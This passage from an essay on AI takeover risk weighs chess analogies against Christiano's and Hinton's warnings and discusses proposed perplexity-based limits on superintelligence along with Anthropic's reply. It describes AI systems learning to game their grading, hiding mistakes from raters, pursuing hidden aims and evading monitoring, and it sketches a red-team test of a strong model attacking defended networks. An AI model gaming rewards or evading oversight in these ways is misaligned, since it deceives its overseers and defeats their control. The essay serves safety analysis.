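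The argument that Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton presented together doesn't rely on chess. As Field summarises it, training rewards AI systems for getting high scores instead of teaching them to help people, and they are learning to game the grading. Training on human ratings is a temporary fix, because a system may give answers that people like while pursuing something else.

The contrast with chess makes this worry stronger. AlphaZero also learned only from a score, but that score measured whether it had won, which was the aim. When a person or another program marks an AI's report, the AI can earn a high mark by hiding a mistake. Critics say AI will find open settings hard to master because they lack an exact score. For the same reason, developers will find it hard to train an AI to pursue the goals they intend.

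A takeover would require capability as well as a bad motive, and Christiano expects a very large gap between AI and human capabilities. He told Patel that there was a reasonable chance of systems within a year that are "much better than humans at almost everything", and that people would have little chance of competing with them. That is close to Bostrom's scenario, though the methods Christiano describes might work with a smaller lead. He bases the forecast on the pace of AI research and the prospect of AI speeding it up further, so showing that chess is a poor guide to politics doesn't answer him. A relevant answer would give reasons to think that automated research will stall, that its products will be weak outside the laboratory, or that developers can fix the grading. In his introduction to the interview, Patel says that Christiano expects better graders to help for the next few generations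 of models, but that Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of controlling a superintelligence.

Hinton compared people supervising a far more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising a tough adult, and said there are few examples in nature of the less intelligent controlling the more intelligent. Like the grandmaster comparison, the five-year-old comparison illustrates what being outclassed would be like, but it assumes that AI will be that far ahead.

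### How much chess should change anyone's mind

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much evidence should move a belief. For a claim *H* and evidence *E*,

odds of *H* after *E* = odds of *H* before × *P*(*E* if *H* is true) / *P*(*E* if *H* is false)

Evidence that is about equally likely whether a claim is true or false hardly changes the odds, however impressive it is. All the probabilities in the table are invented to show how the rule works.

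| Claim | Evidence | Probability before | Chance of the evidence if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open strategic fields leave much room above human skill | Machines are superhuman at chess | 30% | 95% | 90% | 31% |
| No machine can out-think people at anything | Machines are superhuman at chess | 50% | 1% | 50% | 2% |
| General-purpose models will stay narrow | Chess engines can only play chess | 60% | 99% | 97% | 60.5% |
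| Open strategic fields leave much room above human skill | AI runs large organisations far better than the best human teams for years | 30% | 40% | 5% | 77% |

Superhuman chess barely affects the claim about strategy, because engines win by searching a small, exactly defined world very fast, and they could do this whether or not politics and war leave much room above human skill. The two chances differ slightly because the same weakness in human brains might limit people at both chess and strategy. Someone who thinks this link is strong could lower the 90 per cent to 60, which would raise the result to 40 per cent. But they would have to explain why good chess programs would be so much less likely in a world where strategy leaves little room above human skill.

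The same chess result almost disproves the claim that machines can't out-think people at anything, though hardly anyone now makes that claim. The 1 per cent allows for the view that chess doesn't count as thinking.

Stockfish's narrowness also gives critics of AI risk no reason to expect general-purpose models to stay narrow. Critics sometimes point out that Stockfish can't even play draughts, but programmers built it only to play chess. It would be narrow whether or not a model trained on a large part of human writing could become good at almost everything. Evidence about general-purpose models has to come from those models' own results, such as their low scores on unfamiliar phone games or their rising scores on Epoch's tasks.

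The last row gives a hypothetical example of stronger evidence. If AI instead failed to pull ahead after a fair trial, then using the same numbers, the 30 per cent would fall only to about 21 per cent, because AI might fail for other reasons.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to putting probabilities on AI catastrophe. According to the AI Futures Project, they argue that such numbers have no sound basis because there is neither a set of similar past events nor a precise model. The group replies that forecasters also disagree about nuclear war, which Narayanan and Kapoor treat as a more ordinary risk. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 at 16 per cent or less, and another quarter at 40 per cent or more. The chess example avoids most of this dispute because, whatever probability people start from, chess will change it very little if the two chances are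 nearly equal.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that companies would have to show adequate safeguards before exceeding each limit. Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be or who would check it.

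They suggested perplexity as the measure, which OpenAI's chief scientist had put forward a week earlier. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the various techniques behind modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from a single process, training a model to predict a huge body of data. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the token that actually comes next at position *i*, then over *N* tokens

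log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ᵢ

Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score zero. Researchers also call this number the pretraining loss, because it measures the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning.

KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports that OpenAI measured its models on its own internal source code. The main figures are in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts them into the typical (geometric mean) probability that a model gives to the right token, assuming natural logarithms.

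| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

The differences in perplexity look tiny beside the differences in what the models can do. Nobody could tell from the scores alone that a model at 0.76 will prove famous conjectures and one at 0.91 won't. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level. An Elo gap predicts results between two players, but researchers can match a perplexity gap with abilities only after those abilities appear.

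Next-token prediction is an odd measure of how far AI exceeds people. A person guessing the next token of OpenAI's source code would almost certainly do worse than GPT-3.5, even though GPT-3.5 could not have outwitted humanity. Like chess, token prediction has an exact score, and machines are far ahead of people at it. It is more informative than chess because models that got better at it also got better at many other skills. But it compares models with one another, and a threshold for "human level" would have to come from another measure.

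According to Larsen and colleagues, Pachocki names four difficulties: comparing different companies' models, connecting the number to tests that people can act on, allowing for progress outside pretraining, and not knowing the lowest possible score. That lowest score is the irreducible error, which exists because some of what programmers write next is unpredictable. A model's log-perplexity is the sum of this error and the model's own shortfall. The fall from 0.99 to 0.76 would have removed 59 per cent of the shortfall if the lowest possible score were 0.6, but only a third if it were 0.3.

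Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomes the proposal, publishes Anthropic's own loss curve and calls loss an excellent research tool, but argues that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most serious is that it ignores reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) reports his examples. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that GPT-4o's loss was also roughly the same as o3's, although o3 scores 22 points higher. Mowshowitz observes that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed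 in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 was much more capable. Their loss has fallen quickly since GPT-5.2.

Kaplan's other two points concern how companies would respond to a limit. Companies could change their training so that the loss got worse while the model stayed just as capable. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Real evasion would be subtler, but they think competent auditors could catch much of it.

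Companies could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce systems with unintended aims. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its thousands of training environments contributed to recent incidents. This is the problem behind Christiano's warning, so a limit on perplexity alone might slow the growth of the capability gap but make the systems less trustworthy.

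Larsen and colleagues still favour the limit as a first step for others to build on. They worry most that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them. If someone then stole the methods or broke the agreement, a model far beyond the limit could appear very quickly, so the last measured gap would be a poor guide to the next one.

Kaplan wants companies to track three more things: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are more relevant to the catastrophic scenarios than perplexity is. The speed of research bears on whether one system could get far ahead of everyone else, and the ability to evade monitoring bears on whether many ordinary systems could act together unnoticed. Detecting a lead in one dangerous field requires tests in that field, because an average over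 many skills could hide it.

None of these measures includes the human side, with its tools, its resources and its own AI. Researchers could add it with a test modeled on odds chess. They could give a team of defenders control of a simulated network and a weaker model that they trust, have a stronger model attack the network, and vary the defenders' head start until the two sides were evenly matched. That head start would measure the capability gap for that task. Researchers would have to repeat the test with each new model, and with attackers trained against human defenders, because such training could change the result as quickly as it did for Leela.
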